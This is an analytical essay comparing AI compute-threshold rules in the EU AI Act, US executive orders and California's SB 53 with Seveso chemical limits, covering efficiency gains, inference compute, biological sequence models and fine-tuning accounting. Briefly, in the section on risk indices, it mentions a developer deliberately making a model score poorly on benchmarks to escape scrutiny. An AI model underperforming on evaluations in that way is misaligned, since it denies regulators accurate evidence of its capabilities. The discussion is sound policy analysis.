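The bottom row is not credible as a forecast, because it would mean that anyone could match one of the best models of 2023 by renting a single chip for a day or two. A rate of 60 might hold for a short period, for particular skills, or for small models that learn from large ones, but it can't have held for three years across everything a model does. The rates of 3 and 6 are more believable, and they are already a problem for a fixed threshold. At 6 times a year, the compute needed to match the 2023 model would fall within three years below even the 10^23 line that helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. At 3 times a year, that would take a little over four years.

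More efficient training also lets a developer build a more capable model while staying just under the threshold. After three years of progress, 10^25 operations can achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023 if efficiency grows 3 times a year, or more than 2 × 10^27 if it grows 6 times a year.

A tonne of chlorine, by contrast, is as poisonous today as it was when the first Seveso Directive was adopted, so the 10-tonne limit still corresponds to the same toxic cloud. If chlorine became six times as toxic every year, legislators would have to cut the limit to 46 kilograms after three years to keep the hazard constant. If it became three times as toxic every year, they would still have to cut the limit to 370 kilograms.

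Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold can still work if regulators stop using it to mark a fixed level of capability. Developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models rather than cheaper ones, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The most advanced models should therefore still be near the top of the compute ranking. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time.

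That may be a good way to find new dangers, but it does little about old ones. Suppose a 2023 model could help a criminal attack a hospital's computers. Even if a hundred better models had appeared since, a cheaper model with the same ability would be just as useful to the criminal in 2026, unless the hospital had improved its defences.

### Computation at use

Computation used after training can also improve a model's results. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer by writing out more steps. A user can also ask for many answers and choose the best, or put the model inside a program that lets it search the internet, run code and try again when something fails. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the AI Act and the revoked American executive order attach no duties to computation used after training.

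Generating an answer takes very little compute compared with training. Each token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter. For R1 that is 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, or about 7.4 × 10^14 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. R1 would have to generate more than four billion such answers to use as much compute as V3's training did.

Even a small amount of compute spent running a model can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt a model makes to find a working attack on a piece of software has an independent 1% chance of success. A hundred attempts would produce at least one working attack about 63% of the time, and 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. At 10,000 tokens each, 500 attempts with R1 would take about 4 × 10^17 operations, roughly a nine-millionth of the compute used to train V3. Repeated attempts work well only when the user can easily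 tell which one succeeded. Running an attack against a test computer shows whether it works, but checking 500 recipes for a poison would be slow and dangerous.

Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. In a more extreme hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that normally needs 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24 if the user compensates with enough computation later. Two people with the same model can therefore get very different capabilities from it, depending on how much computation they use.

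Seveso makes some allowance for how an operator uses a substance. For example, the limit for o-xylene is far lower when it is held above its boiling point. The AI Act does not similarly adjust its 10^25 threshold for a model that can generate reasoning for hours or control a computer.

Erben and colleagues defend leaving this computation out. Other firms and individual users often decide how much computation to use for each answer, and a threshold for developers can't easily cover a decision that someone else makes after release. Erben and colleagues would count the computation if a developer built the same techniques into the training process. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it also means that a model's legal total stays the same when a new program makes it much better at hacking.

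Regulators could separately supervise the computation used to run a model. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it, and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. The methods work best against ordinary users and with the cooperation of the company running the model. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Monitoring individual requests is also more intrusive than recording the size of a training run, because the requests may reveal what a person is reading, planning or worried about.

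### From capability to harm

Even if compute predicted general capability perfectly, the models trained with the most compute would not necessarily be the best at dangerous tasks. A developer can use compute to teach a model more languages, which Hooker notes can take a lot of it because the languages compete for the model's limited capacity. This may make the model much more useful to people who speak those languages, but it adds little to its ability to break into a bank's computers. Another developer could use the same amount of compute to train a model on computer code and network security.

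Hooker acknowledges that some harms grow with model size. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more unusual passages from their training data, which may include private information. But she points out that these problems already appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. There is much less evidence about where the danger begins for the disasters that worry lawmakers most.

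Her argument about how models learn may support a compute threshold. She writes that small models pick up common patterns quickly and that extra scale mostly helps with rare material. Specialist knowledge about weapons or obscure software is presumably rare in ordinary text, so the abilities that most concern a regulator could depend on scale more than the average benchmark score does, at least until a developer trains a smaller model on that material directly.

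How much harm a dangerous capability causes depends on attackers, defenders and access, which a FLOP count doesn't include. Heim and Koessler add that greater capability has two opposing effects on the risk from accidents. People use a more capable model more widely and trust it with more important work, so its failures can do more damage. But it may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and so fail less often. They say there isn't enough data to tell which effect is larger.

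### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, and think most AI rules shouldn't depend on it. Hooker argues that the compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. They all agree on many of the facts, including the effects of better algorithms, but Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler about how much a crude measure can achieve.

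Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 outperformed BLOOM with less than 5% as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a tenth of another's parameters and ten times its training data takes just as much compute to train. Many of them also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that methods have improved but not that compute is useless for ranking models of the same age. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are better evidence for Hooker's argument, since OpenAI released both in the same year and GPT-5, the later model, probably used less compute.

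Hooker also objects that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which level of compute, so lawmakers had no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler accept that the right level is highly uncertain. But a filter works if it misses few dangerous models and exempts most harmless ones, and it can do that even if the threshold is rather arbitrary and doesn't mark the exact point where danger starts.

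The more serious problem is a capable model that falls below the threshold. Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker that the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. That could work for R1, which became famous and which anyone can download and test. It would work less well for a model that a company used privately or sold to a few customers. The Commission's small evaluation unit would first have to learn that the model was worth examining, because the threshold meant to flag such models would have missed it.

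Heim and Koessler also expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, leaving regulators time to respond. Reasoning models became important within months of their paper. This doesn't entirely refute them, since the largest developers still use enormous amounts of compute and GPT-4.5 followed the older trend. But a shift that lets a developer do the same work with a tenth of the compute is hard to call gradual when a law takes years to amend. The threshold may encourage more such shifts because, as Erben and colleagues note, it gives developers a reason to prefer methods that use less compute, whatever their other merits.

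So a high FLOP count is a good reason to examine a model, but a low count is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Tonnage is clearly a better measure of hazard, because each tonne of ammonium nitrate contains a limited amount of energy. Nobody knows how capable a model a developer could train with 10^24 operations, and the capability developers get from that much compute has been rising every year.

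Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. Such an index would have covered R1. But it requires a finished model, whereas a developer can calculate compute in advance and protect the model from theft during training. Performance scores are also easier to manipulate than compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable.

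The two approaches would work better together. The Commission could keep the compute threshold for early notice and require a few standard tests for any model above 10^23 FLOP, where developers already have to document their testing. Running a few thousand questions through a finished model costs very little compared with training it. A developer could still make its model do badly on purpose, but it would then have to sell customers a model with poor published scores or explain why the version they were using was so much better.

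## Dioxin, methyl isocyanate and biological sequence models

The AI Act counts every training operation equally towards its 10^25 threshold, whatever data the model learned from. Seveso's limits vary enormously between substances, and some of the most dangerous chemicals have their own very low limits. For about 15 months, the United States had a similar limit for AI models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. It was a thousand times lower than the limit for other models.

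### From 1 kilogram to 25,000 tonnes

The table gives the quantities at which a site enters Seveso's upper tier.

| Substance | Upper-tier quantity | Multiple of the dioxin limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dioxins | 1 kg | 1 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 150 kg | 150 |
| Phosgene | 750 kg | 750 |
| Chlorine | 25 t | 25,000 |
| Petroleum products | 25,000 t | 25 million |

Methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant at Bhopal in India in 1984 and killed thousands of people. The Seveso Directive sets a separate limit for each tier for most substances, but only one limit for methyl isocyanate and one for dioxins. Each presumably applies to both tiers, so a site that reaches 150 kg of methyl isocyanate would go straight from no Seveso duties to all of them.

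Hazard categories alone could not produce such low limits. The strictest category for toxic substances has an upper-tier limit of 20 tonnes. If methyl isocyanate had no entry of its own, an operator could store at least 130 times as much of it before having to write a safety report. Named entries can also be more lenient than the category, as with the LPG in the distributor's yard. But two other flammable gases, hydrogen and acetylene, have a stricter lower-tier limit of 5 tonnes.

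When an operator divides each stock by its own limit, 1 kg of dioxins, 25 tonnes of chlorine and 25,000 tonnes of petrol all come to 1. These amounts wouldn't necessarily do equal harm. Dioxin contaminates land for years while petrol burns in hours, and any exchange rate between the two is partly a matter of opinion. But the law at least sets one, and legislators can argue about it one substance at a time.

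The dioxin entry covers a family of compounds, some far more poisonous than others. A note to the annex therefore gives each compound a factor for its toxicity relative to TCDD, the dioxin that escaped in 1976. The factors come from a 2005 World Health Organization review. The operator multiplies the mass of each compound by its factor and adds the results.

Suppose a waste store contains 0.2 kg of TCDD (factor 1), 5 kg of a compound with a factor of 0.1 and 600 kg of one with a factor of 0.0003. The total is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.88 kg of TCDD equivalent, so the store is below the 1 kg limit although it holds over 600 kg of dioxins and related compounds. Adding 200 grams of TCDD would take it over the limit, while adding the same amount of the weakest compound would raise the total by only 0.06 grams.

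These factors, which come from toxicology, are the nearest thing in the annex to a measurement of hazard per unit.

### The American line for biological models

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, and DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet. A biological sequence model learns patterns in these strings much as a language model learns patterns in text. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes models that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, propose new proteins with a desired property, predict which molecules will bind to each other, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. Researchers use these models to develop drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes. The worry is that the same abilities could help someone design a toxin or modify a pathogen.

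President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 responded to this worry with a separate threshold. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had used "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). In effect, an operation on biological data counted as much as a thousand operations on other data. The order gave no calculation for this ratio. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, interpreted the lower threshold as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern.

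The duties were fairly light. A developer had to tell the government about its training plans, its security and who held the model's parameters. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. It didn't need permission to train or release the model.

Both figures applied only until the Department of Commerce set its own conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposed rule covered only the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to "a separate survey". One difficulty may have been that a model trained only on proteins hardly fits the order's definition of the models it was aimed at. That definition required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness in a wide range of contexts.

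President Trump revoked the order four months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). California and New York later adopted the 10^26 threshold without a lower one for biology. Federal policy has since moved further from mandatory thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, a later order on advanced AI, as continuing an approach based largely on voluntary evaluations, with a focus mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

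### Three models above the line

When Epoch AI compared biological models with the new line in early 2024, it singled out one that was well above it. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb used for Llama 3.1 405B gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware provides a rough check on the training-compute figure. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips for just over 23 weeks. At their rated speed, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. To match the figure, they would have needed to run at about 18% of that speed, which is slightly below the usual range but believable.

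Two later models used more training compute. The American company EvolutionaryScale reports that the largest version of its protein model, ESM3, took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from a wide range of organisms, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of the 10^23 line | Share of the 10^26 line |
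|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | 0.6% |
| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 | 2.2% |

A general threshold would have missed all three by a wide margin, which is the best argument for a separate one. However, the order might have had little effect on xTrimoPGLM-100B, because its developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotechnology company. An American reporting rule is much harder to enforce against them than against a laboratory in California.

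It was also unclear how quickly other models would cross the threshold. Epoch AI counted more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it and estimated that compute for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, most of these models would have had successors above the threshold in little more than a year. But Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that growth had been rapid only from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly.

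Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* supports the same conclusion with a larger and newer collection of 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Reported training compute ranges from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and the largest biology runs still use about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading language models. Compute estimates exist for only a small subset of the collection, so the number of models above 10^23 is unknown. A regulator would have to collect the figures from hundreds of university groups before it could apply that threshold.

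### Outside the EU's definition

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the threshold that the EU's guidelines use as one criterion for a general-purpose model, but Evo 2 probably isn't one. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a model should normally also generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA. An unusually versatile model can still qualify, but predicting the effects of mutations and designing genes are both tasks in one field. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists weather forecasting and gaming among the specialised uses that don't qualify, and protein design seems to belong with them.

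The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so the systemic-risk duties would not cover a purely biological model, even one trained with 10^26 operations. The Commission could not designate it based on its capabilities either, because that power also covers only general-purpose models. If a developer connected the same model to a chatbot so that people could use it in ordinary language, the model might meet the definition of general-purpose.

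Some dangerous materials, including waste, fall outside the CLP classification system on which Seveso's hazard categories depend. If such a material has an equivalent potential for major accidents, the operator must provisionally assign it to the most similar category or named substance. The AI Act has no similar rule for a specialised model that could do the kind of harm the Act's systemic-risk duties are meant to prevent. Most specialised models are harmless research tools, and many come from universities that would struggle with the paperwork. This supports leaving most of them out and covering a short list of exceptions, but the Act has no such list.

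### Whether compute was the right measure

Epoch AI analysed the 1,196 models and found that the availability and quality of data seem to limit biological models more than compute does. It added that compute might be even less relevant to misuse. These doubts carry some weight because Epoch AI usually focuses on training compute.

Experiments on protein models partly support this. For *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Xingyi Cheng and colleagues at BioMap trained over 300 models of up to 10.7 billion parameters. When they used only UniRef, a standard protein database, models that predicted the next amino acid showed diminishing returns. Models that filled in hidden amino acids tended to overfit, fitting the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The researchers reduced both problems by adding metagenomic sequences, which come from the genetic material in whole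 samples of soil, seawater and other environments. So two models with the same FLOP count can perform quite differently depending on their data. But the team also derived scaling laws for protein models, which suggests that compute matters when there is enough varied data.

Small models can also do about as well as much larger ones on some measures. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a Genentech team that trained a model in 24 GPU-hours. It predicted the effects of changes to a protein about as well as ESM-3B, which took over 15,000 times as many GPU-hours. If the team used an A100, training took less than a three-thousandth of the order's 10^23 operations. Another group found that a model with 35 million parameters had a perplexity similar to that of xTrimoPGLM-100B, which is nearly 3,000 times larger. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts sequences,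 so a good score doesn't guarantee that the model can design anything useful. Even so, gaps this large are hard to reconcile with a threshold based on compute alone.

A single threshold also treats different kinds of biological model unequally. Epoch AI separates protein language models, such as the ESM family, from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties. The largest protein language models use roughly ten times as much compute as the largest specialised ones. A threshold of 10^23 would therefore cover the language models much earlier, although there is no evidence that they are ten times as dangerous.

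Chatbots are a further complication because an ordinary language model can explain biology, plan experiments and operate specialised tools for its user. Developers evidently take this possibility seriously, since Epoch AI finds that tests for dangerous biological capabilities are now standard practice for leading language models, which make up 60% of the models in its collection with a documented risk assessment. A protein model gives its user a sequence, and someone without laboratory skills can do little with that. A chatbot may well be the greater hazard in that person's hands, but the order's biological threshold did not cover chatbots.

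The word "primarily" left another gap. Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, learned partly from protein and gene databases but mostly from text, so Epoch AI concludes that the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it. A far larger model could also have been exempt. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences and that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses around 10 trillion tokens. If the average sequence were 200 tokens long, all 7 billion would make up only 14% of the training data. The developer would have used 1.4 × 10^24 operations on proteins, 14 times the lower threshold, without having to report the model.

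Seveso is stricter about mixtures. Its entry for 17 carcinogens also covers mixtures that contain more than 5% of them by weight. An AI rule could do something similar, or could borrow the summation rule and require a report if

biological compute / 10^23 + other compute / 10^26 ≥ 1

The hypothetical model would score about 14. A developer would have to record how much of a model's training data was biological, which is much easier than working out what the model learned from that data.

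The case for using compute as a first filter is weaker for biological sequence models, but it still has some merit. The order provided for the updates that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. The argument that data matters more than compute also partly supports the order, because the type of data determined which limit applied. Large biological models deserve attention because other researchers build on them. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's collection, 253 in all, are adaptations of existing ones, and 58 of these start from the ESM-2 family. The threshold might have been a reasonable way to find the next widely adapted model, though it would have been a poor way to find a small, dangerous one trained from scratch.

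### Controls on data

If data limits what biological models can do, regulators could control the data instead. Some developers already do this voluntarily. The training data for Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3 excludes certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Only about 2% of entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, are viral, and only some of those come from known pathogens. A developer can therefore filter out much of the most worrying material and keep nearly everything else, though the loss may still matter to people who work on vaccines.

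The filter is much less secure once a model's parameters are public, because anyone who has the missing data can fine-tune the model on it and may recover the ability that the developer tried to leave out. For sequences already in open databases, filtering mostly adds work for an attacker. It would be more effective for new data that few laboratories can produce, especially experimental results about what a sequence does, which are much scarcer than sequences. Restricting such data would also slow legitimate research, so the restricted set would have to be small.

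Executive Order 14110 had begun an inquiry into this by directing the Secretary of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on the risks from biological models and from government-held data about pathogens. It also called for screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding. The advantage of screening is that it applies equally to a sequence from a huge model, a tiny one or a textbook, because it takes place at the point where the sequence is turned into physical DNA.

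Excluding leading language models, only 1.4% of the models in Epoch AI's collection, or about 17, have any documented safeguards. About a third of these filter their training data, so the whole collection contains roughly six biology-specific models with this protection. Of all the models, 58% have public code for running them.

Regulators could also sort the tools by what they do. Epoch AI uses nine categories, adapted from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The categories include protein engineering, the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) and the prediction of pathogens' properties. Epoch AI considers the last of these particularly relevant to security, although it is one of the smaller categories. A regulator sorting by purpose would start with those models,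 which a compute threshold might miss.

### What a named entry for AI would need

A chemist can test whether a tank contains chlorine, and the result doesn't depend on what the operator intends to do with it. "Primarily biological sequence data" is a much looser description, which covers a model that improves enzymes for washing powder as well as one that predicts how a virus will mutate. A class based on purpose would be narrower but harder to enforce, because researchers often find new uses for a model. AlphaFold 2, for instance, predicts protein shapes, and others have adapted it to predict which mutations are harmful. The most workable definition would probably combine training data and purpose, for example by covering models trained on more than a set amount of data about human pathogens and exempting uses that a regulator had checked.

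The entry would also need evidence of hazard per unit. The World Health Organization could weight each dioxin because toxicologists had measured its effects. An equivalent study for AI would train a series of biological models that differed only in compute, test them on harmless tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones, and measure how fast performance rose. If performance levelled off early, extra operations would add little hazard and a FLOP threshold would make little sense. The regulator might then count the restricted sequences in the training data, or check whether there were any. Very little of this evidence exists. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's collection have any reported risk-related evaluation before release. Most of those are general language models, and about nine were made for biology.

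Without such evidence, the order's thousandfold difference between the two thresholds was a guess. It may have been a sensible guess. Some of Seveso's tonnages probably were too, but chemical accidents have since given legislators reasons to correct particular entries. The biological threshold was in force too briefly, and applied to too few models, for anyone to learn whether it was too high or too low.

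Someone also has to maintain the list. Executive Order 14110 gave this job to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The department's one proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models, changed the technical definition of a large computing cluster and put off addressing biological models. A president can also revoke an executive order, whereas Seveso's named entries are part of a directive that only new legislation can repeal. A law that set up the list and had a specialist agency propose changes would take longer to create, but it would be harder to repeal than an executive order.

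That agency would have a problem that Seveso's legislators did not, because a public ranking of the biological tools most useful for causing harm would help malicious users choose which to obtain. Seveso's limit for methyl isocyanate is public, but knowing that it is 150 kg doesn't help anyone make or steal the chemical. Epoch AI already removes the information about safeguards from the public version of its database and gives it only to people with a legitimate interest. A regulator might similarly have to keep part of its list confidential and find another way to tell a university laboratory that its model was on it.

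## A fine-tuned copy of a large model, and what is added together

Few firms can afford to train a large AI model from scratch, but many can take a published model and train it further on their own material. Suppose a legal software company downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tunes it on contracts and court judgments. The fine-tuned model has different parameter values from Meta's and may behave quite differently. A regulator has to decide whether the company has made a new model, and whether Meta's training compute counts towards its total.

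### One third of the original

According to the AI Act's preamble, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act has no test for when the firm that did the fine-tuning becomes a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines supply one. A downstream modifier, meaning a person or firm that further trains someone else's model, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the further training used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

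A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. Erben and colleagues estimate the compute for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. They assume that Meta used 9,000 training steps, with 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens in each step. That makes 144 billion tokens, so the compute is

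6 × (405 × 10^9) × (144 × 10^9) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 1% of the original training compute, but it is only an educated guess because Meta didn't publish the number of examples per step. If it is right, the legal software company could run 36 such rounds and still use just under a third of the original compute. With 512 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, each round would take about 20 days, and all 36 about two years. Most firms would do much less. A company with 100 million tokens of contracts would use about 2.4 × 10^20 operations to train on them once, which is a fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

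The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It chose a fraction over a fixed number of operations because the same training data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A firm that retrains every parameter meets the criterion if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, or about 5.2 trillion in this case. If the firm instead freezes the original parameters and trains only a small added part, Erben and colleagues note that each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six. The firm could then process about 7.8 trillion tokens, half as many as Meta did, before reaching the threshold.

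If the company did pass a third, it would have to notify the Commission. The Commission presumes that a modified version of a model with systemic risk also poses systemic risk, so the company would have to evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks and keep it secure. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data would need to cover only the modification.

*EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the final guidelines keep the one-third figure from the Commission's earlier proposal but apply it only to downstream firms. Meta could double Llama's training compute, and the Commission would still treat it as the same model.

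The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not seem to have been revised. The official download page gives the publication date as 18 July 2025 and lists no newer version. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint, since the day and month are the same.

### When the original figure is secret

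Meta published enough information to work out a third of Llama's training compute, but many developers don't publish that much. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the legal threshold instead. That is a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it is any other general-purpose model.

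| Original training compute | Modifier's limit if the figure is known | Modifier's limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is always at least as strict as the rule it replaces, and for a model just below the systemic-risk threshold it is about 90 times stricter. A small firm could therefore acquire a provider's duties because another company kept the original model's training compute secret. This may encourage modifiers to choose models from developers that disclose more, but if it doesn't, the burden falls on the modifier.

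The fallback probably matters most for models that anyone can download but whose developers haven't said how much data they used. Customers usually fine-tune a closed model on its developer's servers. The Commission says control over the parameters may then be important in deciding who modified the model. If it decides the developer did, the extra training is part of the original model's lifecycle.

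### Two ways of counting

To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This cumulative compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of some synthetic data. For other models, "training compute" means only the operations that directly contributed to updating the parameters, so one model can have two totals.

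Distillation can produce a large gap between the narrow and broad counts. Suppose the legal software company has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private and uses it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter for each token. The small model is apparently below the 10^23 line on the narrow count. The broad count adds the two figures, for a total of about 8.6 × 10^23, which is still well below 10^25.

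Neither total includes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train Llama, even though the small model benefits from them. Including them seems hard. If the whole amount counted towards every distilled model, thousands of small models would fall into the strictest class. A fairer share would depend on how much ability the small model gained from the large one, and Erben and colleagues find no reliable way to convert such gains into operations.

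Erben and colleagues recommend including computation by default. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

Erben and colleagues test this on AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to train on the result, so a count limited to parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. They count the self-play computation because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the system that produced them. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning in which a language model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

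The Commission's guidelines and the study agree on most kinds of computation, but they differ on private synthetic data and on combined models.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating reusable text that stays private | Count, including discarded samples | Exclude |
| Generating text that is public | Exclude | Exclude |
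| Training the larger model used in distillation | Exclude | Exclude |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Exclude | Exclude, unless the two models train each other |
| Merging models | Count the compute behind all the merged parameters | Count a shared base once, then add each model's extra training |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Count the compute behind the existing parameters | Count only the largest model |

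Merging averages the parameters of several models into one. If the company made three versions of Llama, for law, medicine and coding, with 3.5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning each, the merged model would total about 3.9 × 10^25 operations by Erben and colleagues' method. Counting Meta's training three times would give about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. The guidelines don't state whether a shared base counts once or several times. It should surely count once, since Meta trained it only once.

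The total is harder to settle for a mixture-of-experts model built from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations. On the Commission's wording it seems to be 10^26, while Erben and colleagues would put it at 10^25. They argue that such a combination mostly uses abilities its parts already had. They concede that a developer could hide computation by joining one large model to several slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of it. Under the Seveso rules, an operator who brought ten tanks of chlorine to one site couldn't count only the largest.

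### A 20% allowance and a 2% rule

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute. They based this figure on measurement error. For 23 models, estimates from hardware and estimates from the model's design differed by an average factor of 1.4. The geometric mean of two such estimates (the square root of their product) is about 18% above the lower one, which they rounded up to 20%.

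For Llama 3.1 405B, 20% of the total is 7.6 × 10^24 operations, or nearly 22 rounds of the fine-tuning described above. The Commission did not adopt the allowance, though its 30% margin for error leaves some room for small omissions.

Seveso's 2% rule is much tighter for any one substance, but it doesn't cap how many substances an operator may leave out, whereas the 20% allowance covers all minor operations together. More importantly, Seveso also requires a small store to be where it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

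The equivalent condition for AI would concern how a small operation affects the rest of the model. This matters because the post-training that made DeepSeek-R1 a leading reasoning model took about 20% of its compute, right at the limit of the allowance.

Erben and colleagues partly deal with this by letting the regulator require providers to count any technique that raises particular concerns, however little computation it uses. But the operator of a chemical site has to check a substance's location before leaving it out. An AI provider could wait for the regulator to ask, and the regulator might not know the technique existed.

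### Later training under California's law

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and has no one-third rule. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 in updates would exceed the threshold. Its later training would also count in Europe.

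SB 53 is less clear about a firm that modifies someone else's model, because it defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power that developer has used, or intends to use, to train the model. If the legal software company added 7 × 10^25 operations to Llama, the combined total would be 1.08 × 10^26, but the company could argue that the law doesn't apply to it because it supplied only 7 × 10^25 of them. In Europe, it would be well over the one-third limit and would take on the systemic-risk duties.

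This hardly matters for the fine-tuning that firms actually do. A round of 3.5 × 10^23 operations brings Llama's total to about 3.84 × 10^25, which is far below California's threshold. The modifier also takes on no provider duties in Europe.

### What stays out of the sum

Seveso adds up different substances' shares of their thresholds across a whole site, separately for each type of hazard, because one operator controls them all and one accident could involve several. Neither AI law adds a developer's separate models together. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each, or 9 × 10^25 in total, and the AI Act would not presume systemic risk for any of them.

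That is less of a gap than it would be for chemicals, because ten separate models don't combine in a single accident the way chemicals stored together can. Erben and colleagues make a similar argument about ensembles, in which software sends each question to the most suitable of several models or chooses the best of their answers. They expect an ensemble to do little that its members couldn't do separately, so they would not add up the members' compute. This is plausible when the software only chooses between answers, but less convincing when several models divide up a long task and correct each other's mistakes.

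Running copies don't count either, nor do successive modifications by different firms. Suppose three firms modify the model in turn, each using 30% of the existing total. The compute behind Llama would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 8.3 × 10^25 without any firm adding as much as a third of the total it received. If "the original model" always means Meta's version, the three could still add almost 3.8 × 10^25 between them. The European Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding these contributions together. The Commission could argue that one of the changes was significant anyway, since the one-third criterion is only indicative, but it would first have to find the change. Under Seveso, the operator of a site is responsible for everything stored there, however many suppliers delivered it.

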